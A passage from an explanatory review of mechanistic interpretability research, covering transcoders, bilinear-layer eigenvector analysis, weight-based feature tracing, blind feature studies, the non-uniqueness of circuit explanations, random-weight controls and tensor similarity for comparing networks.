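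Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and a transcoder respond to small changes in their input, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of response. The full transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone. The rest scored about 0.05.

These results may not carry over to GPT-2 small, which has a different kind of MLP. A feature without a matching neuron can also be useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

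Still, the greater-than reading relies on a few features from one transcoder per layer, and Dunefsky and colleagues do not report whether training with a different random seed produces the same features. Checking would take little compute, since training a GPT-2 small transcoder took them about half an hour on one GPU.

### Why deeper bilinear models need output directions

A bilinear layer needs no substitute, but calculating its eigenvectors requires first choosing an output direction to explain. In a one-layer classifier, the logits are the obvious choice. In the middle of a language model, the layer's output goes into the residual stream, where many later components use it in different ways. The layer's weights do not show which output directions are meaningful.

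Pearce and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require choosing directions in advance. It puts all the interaction matrices into a single table, with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, and applies singular value decomposition. This gives a set of output directions ordered by size, each with its own interaction matrix. They demonstrate the method on an MNIST classifier. It uses only weights, but a direction can be large without being meaningful or mattering much on real inputs.

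For language models, they instead took output directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's outputs. They list this as a limitation, because the autoencoders depend on a dataset. With a second autoencoder for the MLP's inputs, one can also write an output feature's activation in terms of input features. Leaving out biases and the autoencoder's errors, it is

ReLU(Σ mᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ), summed over all pairs of input features i and j,

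where zᵢ is the activation of input feature i. The number mᵢⱼ comes from the weights of the bilinear layer and the two autoencoders, and gives the strength of the interaction between the two features.

### The "not good" circuit

Pearce and colleagues applied this to a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They focused on two output features in layer 4 that respond to words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely, and the other does the same for negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". The two features' decoder vectors point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

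The first of these, which the researchers call the not-good feature, makes "good" more likely after "not". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that favour negative words. Features of the same kind interact little with each other, so the output feature needs both kinds. In effect, if "bad" was the likely prediction and a "not" appears, the circuit shifts the prediction towards "good".

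The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. This is close to the expected pattern, because multiplying two conditions together, as in the Othello rule "theirs and mine", gives eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the positive term is larger than the negative one.

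The two eigenvectors only roughly reproduce the feature's activation. The correlation between the approximation and the activation is 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 over inputs where the feature is active. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about 44 and 58 per cent of the variance (the squares of the correlations), leaving much of what drives the feature unexplained.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. They probably chose it more for being easy to interpret than for its good fit, since two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features in the three language models they tested. The example shows that a bilinear layer can contain a circuit this simple, but not how many features have one.

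The fit also depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues found that training the autoencoders for longer greatly improved the approximations while barely changing other measures of quality. The language model's weights did not change, so the apparent simplicity of its computation depended partly on how well the autoencoders had learned to represent its activations.

There is also no known correct answer to check the circuit against. The researchers named the features based on the text that activates them most, and the correlation is between two descriptions of the layer. Removing the negation features and checking whether the model stops switching to "good" would test whether the circuit matters to the model's predictions.

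### Strong weights compared with a traced prompt

Golimblevskaia and colleagues looked at whether strong connections in the weights also appear when a transcoder-equipped model processes a prompt. Their method, WeightLens, makes two assumptions:

- A connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. For connections between features, the cutoff is three standard deviations from the average.
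- If the weights strongly link a token to a feature, and the link reflects what the feature really does, the feature should activate on that token in any context or none.

The second assumption is the reason for running each candidate token through the model by itself.

Their main example is feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which responds to forms of the word "all". Two of its strong connections in the weights come from feature 8684 in layer 18 (the shared number is a coincidence) and feature 4888 in layer 16. Both connections also appear in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". The graph also includes a connection one step further back, from feature 1735 in layer 0 to the layer 18 feature.

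This agreement is not fully independent evidence, because both calculations use the same transcoders and the connection from the weights helps determine the edge in the graph. A very strong connection will therefore usually appear in the graph whenever both features are active. The graph also shows that the features are active together on this prompt, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the transcoders.

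The same feature shows how a de-embedding can mislead. The tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. All three are second halves of names, so someone looking only at the weights might have labelled it a feature for names.

The attribution graph gives a better explanation. On the prompt, the largest contributions come from the embedding of "all" (8.91) and the layer 18 feature (8.03). The weights did contain the right answer, but one step further back, in the de-embedding of the layer 18 feature, which lists "All", "all" and "ALL". The graph may give the embedding of "all" a larger role than the de-embedding does because the graph also counts routes through attention heads.

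Checking tokens individually removes false leads like "Penh", but it can also remove real ones. A feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to a layer 3 feature that responds to code for drawing graphs. That connection makes sense, but "plots" alone does not activate the layer 3 feature. The connection may matter only inside code, or not at all, and it is impossible to tell which from the weights alone.

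WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8 per cent of transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the two newer models are harder to read this way because of how they encode word positions. The greater-than tests used GPT-2 small, the most favourable of the three models.

### How a large weight can link features that never occur together

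A transcoder has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, and some overlap for that reason alone.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions. An early feature for citations writes (0.8, 0.6) to it, and one for French text writes (1, 0). A later feature detects citations, with encoder vector (0.8, 0.6) and bias −0.9. Its connection from the citation feature is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its connection from the French feature is 0.8. If each early feature has an activation of 1 when present, the later feature activates on a citation, because 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 is positive, but not on French text, because 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 is negative. Someone who read only the connections would conclude that the later feature responds to French nearly as much as to citations.

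Turner, Wu and Batson (Transformer Circuits Thread) trained a one-layer transformer and calculated the direct connections among its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" pushes the model towards predicting "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection. It runs straight from an input token to an output token, so it can't be a transcoder error.

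The researchers used about 537 million tokens of text to estimate how much each connection changes the model's predictions. By this measure, the connection to "utions" fell to about a thousandth of the strongest ones from "IN", and "E" rose to second place. Deleting the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01. Deleting the smallest connections instead raised it much more.

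Some large weights are informative. In the same model, a feature for Chinese text connects most strongly to pieces of Chinese characters. But telling the useful weights from the misleading ones took a great deal of data. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem.

According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), weights show every channel that a model could use, while an attribution graph shows those that it uses on one prompt. By that distinction, the number tokens in the weight-based lists of the greater-than test were evidence only of a channel the model could use.

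### Reading features blind

It is harder to keep an analyst's prior knowledge out of a reading than to keep data out. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to exclude prior knowledge in their blind case studies of nine randomly chosen features from the layer 8 transcoder for GPT-2 small.

The researchers in these studies could not look at the tokens in a prompt and referred to prompts only by number. They could use anything calculated from weights, including de-embeddings. They could also run the model on the hidden prompts and trace which earlier features contributed, so the studies used activations as well as weights.

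For feature 355, the researchers started with a prompt on which it was strongly active. The features contributing from the current token had de-embeddings full of semicolons, while features at earlier positions pointed to an opening bracket, a surname and a year. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature for words such as "Accessed" and "Springer". They guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this from the text, where one of the strongest examples was "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

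Many of those examples also had a comma before the year, which the trace had not shown. But the comma made little difference to the feature's activation, which was 12.5 on a citation with one and 12.1 on a citation without. When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, both activations fell to about 4.9. The transcoders were good enough to identify the feature but reproduced less than half of its activation.

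Under the original rules, researchers could work out much of the hidden text from a list of active MLP 0 features, because these features often respond to a single token. In a restricted version, they therefore could not use any information about which MLP 0 features were active on a prompt, but they could still calculate which of these features had strong connections to later ones. The results table lists seven restricted studies, although the main text mentions six.

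| Feature | Version | Guess | What the text showed | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Ordinary | Semicolons in citations | The same | Success |
| 235 | Ordinary | Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 1447 | Restricted | The word "all" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | Restricted | "Said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| 4911 | Restricted | "Though" or "although" starting a clause | The same | Success |
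| 6414 | Restricted | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic | The same | Success |
| 2725 | Restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Restricted | "With a total estimated…" | A broader feature of the local context | Failure |
| 9030 | Restricted | Biology as a subject of study | Several subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

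Five successes out of nine is a respectable result for features chosen at random, though one of the five was a guess that the feature makes little sense. The two failures were partly right. The guess for feature 479 fitted many of the strongest examples but not the weaker ones, and the guess for feature 9030 named one of the right subjects. Both guesses were too narrow, which can easily happen when a researcher traces only a few prompts.

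In the study of feature 479, much of the input came from earlier tokens through attention heads, and several of the de-embeddings along those routes were inconclusive. The feature for "all" was easy to interpret because nearly all of its input came from the current token. This fits Golimblevskaia and colleagues' finding that weights work best for features that depend on single tokens.

The researchers made their guesses blind, but they then compared those guesses with the text themselves, so their verdicts were not blind. They could have given someone else the nine guesses and the nine sets of examples in random order and asked which belonged together. That would have measured how specific the guesses were, and a vague description such as "largely uninterpretable" would have received less credit.

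## Could a wrong mechanism pass the same test

Hiding the text from researchers, as Dunefsky and colleagues did in their blind studies, makes it harder for them to read their expectations into a feature, but a wrong explanation could still fit the evidence as well as the right one. A match supports an explanation only if rival explanations would probably have failed the same test, and researchers rarely tried any rivals in the tests on known mechanisms.

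### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list and check every candidate explanation. One network computed the XOR of two inputs.

One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. In the XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly. An interpretation is a consistent way to assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons, and each circuit had about 536 of them on average, which makes roughly 45,000 explanations in total.

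The second strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for parts of the network that implement it. A candidate passes if swapping a part's activations between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. This search found 159 perfect mappings.

A neuron can have several interpretations because its activation is a number, while a logical operation gives only true or false. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs, a and b, are false, 0.5 when one is true, and 1 when both are true. The label "a or b" fits every input if a researcher counts activations above 0.25 as true, and "a and b" fits every input if the cutoff is 0.75.

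Testing more inputs would not have settled which explanation was right, because XOR has only four. Larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues counted 3,209 valid circuits in a small part of a network trained on MNIST. These totals may overstate how much the explanations differ, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. But "a or b" and "a and b" are different accounts of what a neuron does.

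### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues leave this question open. Any explanation that lets researchers predict and control a network's behaviour may be good enough if that is all they want to do, but they may need stricter criteria if they want to know how the network works.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) argues that several sets of components can each account for the same step because researchers wrongly treat low-level components as the variables of a high-level explanation. On this view, many of the 85 circuits could be versions of one explanation, described in too much detail.

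If that were generally true, circuits found with different settings should at least behave alike. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small, using the task of predicting who receives something. Mahale varied seven choices, such as the search algorithm and the replacement signals, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

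The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections and had a functional agreement of 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mahale also converted each circuit into a standard statement about where the behaviour is and how many parts it involves. The location was the early layers in the most common statement and the late layers in the next most common.

Differences in circuit size explain part of this result. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, while others had up to 10,000. If a circuit of 10 connections lies inside one of 1,000, the two share only 1 per cent of their combined connections. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but reasonable choices still led to conflicting accounts.

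In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found similar ambiguity among single neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. One model then answered "France" instead of "Paris".

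This shifted the model's preference to the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the shift alone. Such pairs were more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

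The measurements also vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's causal effect can change greatly from one input to the next. They argue that researchers should treat a circuit as a statistical estimate.

### Same answers, same steps, same function

Dunefsky and colleagues showed that a few transcoder features can replace MLP 10 on 100 date prompts with little loss. This is evidence that the substitute gives similar answers on those prompts. The claim that the features are steps in GPT-2 small's own computation needs its own evidence, as does the claim that the substitute would agree with the model on every input.

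Two mechanisms can agree on every input and still take different steps. Olah points out that many different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a small example in a hand-built network, where the transcoder matched every output with a lookup table that skipped the network's intermediate step.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Transcoders, greater-than | Bilinear classifier, hidden rule |
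|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers on tested inputs | Run both and compare | Similar scores on 100 prompts | Guaranteed if all eigenvectors are kept |
| Same intermediate steps | Change a step and compare the effects | Not tested for the features in MLP 10 | Eigenvectors need not be the network's own units |
| Same answers on all inputs | Compare weights, or test unusual inputs | Not tested | Guaranteed if all eigenvectors are kept |

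Olah gives one reason to trust that per-layer transcoders get the intermediate steps right. Each transcoder must reproduce a layer's output from that layer's real input, with only one nonlinearity in between. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, which can skip steps.

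But even a single layer can go wrong, as Olah's transcoder for absolute values did when one input kept recurring in the training data. For example, a feature could detect the input (1, 1, 1) by adding the three numbers and subtracting 2. Its activation would be 1, and it would correctly output (1, 1, 1). If the first number falls to 0.9, the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) instead of the correct (0.9, 1, 1).

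Comparing Jacobians, which record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, can detect this error. When Olah penalised differences between the two Jacobians during training, the special feature disappeared, though some others remained slightly inaccurate.

Olah doesn't expect a perfect match in real models. A feature may be spread over neurons that also serve other features, which produces small side effects that a good explanation should leave out. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a score of about 0.3 for a Gemma transcoder, but there is therefore no obvious passing score to compare it with. However, keeping only the MLP's own most active neurons, which requires no training, matched or beat the transcoder across the late layers.

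### Random weights

If a method finds equally convincing features in a trained network and in one with random weights, it has not shown that the trained network's features result from learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and randomised copies of them. A language model described each feature and then used the description to judge which tokens had activated it.

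In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. The test could still detect a failure, since scores were near chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding. Most features in random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

This matters for the greater-than test because a random network might also have features whose top tokens are numbers. A suitable control would keep GPT-2 small's embeddings, randomise its other weights, train new transcoders and again count how many top tokens are numbers. A control that needs less compute would shuffle the output-value matrix of head 9.1. Nobody appears to have published either control.

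The control might be easier to pass on Othello. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

Researchers can also randomise part of the interpretability tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stays at or near random values. The fully trained ones explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at detecting a concept with one feature in only 21, and at causal editing in only 20. With three training runs per version, these comparisons could easily miss moderate differences.

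### Training the transcoder again

Shabalin and Piotrowski's retraining experiment is the most direct published control on transcoders. Many features had no close match in a second run, and those that did accounted for only 29.6 per cent of all activations in the smallest transcoder and 13.7 per cent in the largest.

Starting training with encoder vectors close to the directions of the MLP's own neurons raised the share of features with such encoders from 11 to 92 per cent. Training converged to the same loss, and did so faster. The loss therefore could not be used to distinguish these two very different sets of features.

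Some of the instability may be less serious than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoder features that rarely reappear individually across runs are concentrated in subspaces that do reappear. Two runs can therefore represent the same activity with different feature directions. If this is also true of transcoders, researchers repeating the greater-than test should compare the subspaces spanned by the date features as well as the individual features.

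Cutoffs cause further differences. Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed one feature at a time, which changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When Li transferred graphs between training runs, much of what the graphs lost was on features just below the cutoff.

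Li proposed a graph that applies the cutoff again after each change. In one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median error in predicting feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121. Although the new graph described the autoencoders better, it was worse at predicting how the same changes affected the language model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

Some transcoder features have passed a stronger test. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching those neurons in three public transcoders, and removing the features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. However, the features that passed were close copies of neurons, and they suspected that a weaker group of less closely aligned features was an artefact of training.

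### New prompts and cases that should fail

Before the main run, Mahale fixed the thresholds for success and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes. Anyone repeating the greater-than test could similarly decide in advance how many number tokens would count as a match and set a rule for excluding features. They would then not have to decide whether to drop a feature like 5315 after seeing its effect.

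Testing on new prompts guards against features that work only on the prompts used to select them. But Yavuz shows that a group of neurons can pass this test without carrying the relevant information. In a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about capitals, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. The reduction was 24 per cent on new questions, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

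When Yavuz instead gave the neurons their activations from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but showed no sign of carrying information about the particular question.

The date features could have the same weakness, because Dunefsky and colleagues tested them by setting the other features to zero. A better test would be to replace the date features' activations for 1732 with those for 1760. If these features represent the start year, their contribution should shift towards endings above 60.

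A good test also includes cases where the method should find nothing. Given the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", GPT-2 small repeats the year and uses different components. If a traced graph still shows the greater-than features driving the answer, the method may be detecting dates rather than the comparison. This control cannot test connections computed from weights alone, because they are the same for both prompts. One could also train the bilinear classifier on MNIST images with random labels, which should not produce a single dominant eigenvector.

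### Comparing two bilinear networks exactly

For bilinear networks, researchers can compare functions without choosing any prompts. They can use tensor similarity, a score that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in May 2026 and used in their backdoor experiment.

Comparing raw weights doesn't work, because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged. One can reorder the hidden units, swap a unit's two input vectors, or double one and halve the other. Tensor similarity removes these differences by multiplying out the weights into interaction matrices and keeping only the symmetric parts. In its simplest form, the similarity of two such matrices A and B is

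sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables of numbers. With several outputs, the sums run over all of their matrices.

In the earlier example, one network multiplied x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂, and another computed x₁² − x₂² from separate squares. Their original interaction matrices have a similarity of 0.71. Removing the antisymmetric parts makes the matrices identical, so the similarity becomes 1.

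The experiments use a refined version. For one output of a layer without biases, it defines

⟨A, B⟩ = 2 Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ + (Σ Aᵢᵢ)(Σ Bᵢᵢ).

This equals the average product of the two outputs when every input is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The score therefore matches the result of comparing the networks on unlimited random noise, but it is calculated exactly.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units to do modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly learned these pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed at chance until later, when it jumped to perfect.

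Comparing saved versions of the network revealed three stages: the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after it reached perfect accuracy. Earlier work had shown that networks can solve this task with waves of particular frequencies. In this network, the frequencies settled only near the end of training. The similarity score tracked this change, but the researchers identified the frequencies separately, from the embeddings.

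In the backdoor experiment with the black diamond, comparing raw weights gave a gap of only 0.15 between versions from before and after the change, compared with 0.24 for tensor similarity. In a related test, the similarity score for the digit 9 fell when the researchers removed that digit from the training data and recovered when they restored it, which again located the change in the correct output.

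Tensor similarity could make the hidden-rule test more precise. Casper's rule is close to one squared term with a threshold, so researchers could write it directly as a bilinear layer. They could then calculate how similar the trained classifier is to that layer, instead of judging the match by how the eigenvector looks.

The result would need careful interpretation, because MNIST images are not random noise. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine kinds of input. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the networks' outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them, but only 0.61 when the last number was always −10. There, many weights had no effect on the answer but still affected tensor similarity. Pixels at the edge of MNIST images are almost always dark, so the weights on those pixels could cause the same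 problem.

The method also requires networks built from multiplications. It can't compare a transcoder with GPT-2 small's MLP, because both contain other nonlinearities. The paper's largest example is a language model with two attention layers and about 2.9 million weights.

In deeper networks, removing every irrelevant difference would take too much computation, so the algorithm removes them within each layer separately. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and multiplies the results, while another does the same with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Both output x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the simple form of the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0. Networks that compute the same function can therefore get a low score, although a score of 1 still guarantees that their functions are the same up to a positive factor.

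Within a single layer, the score cannot be used to choose between descriptions of the same function. For example, the Othello rule "theirs and mine" can be written as either a product or a difference of squares.
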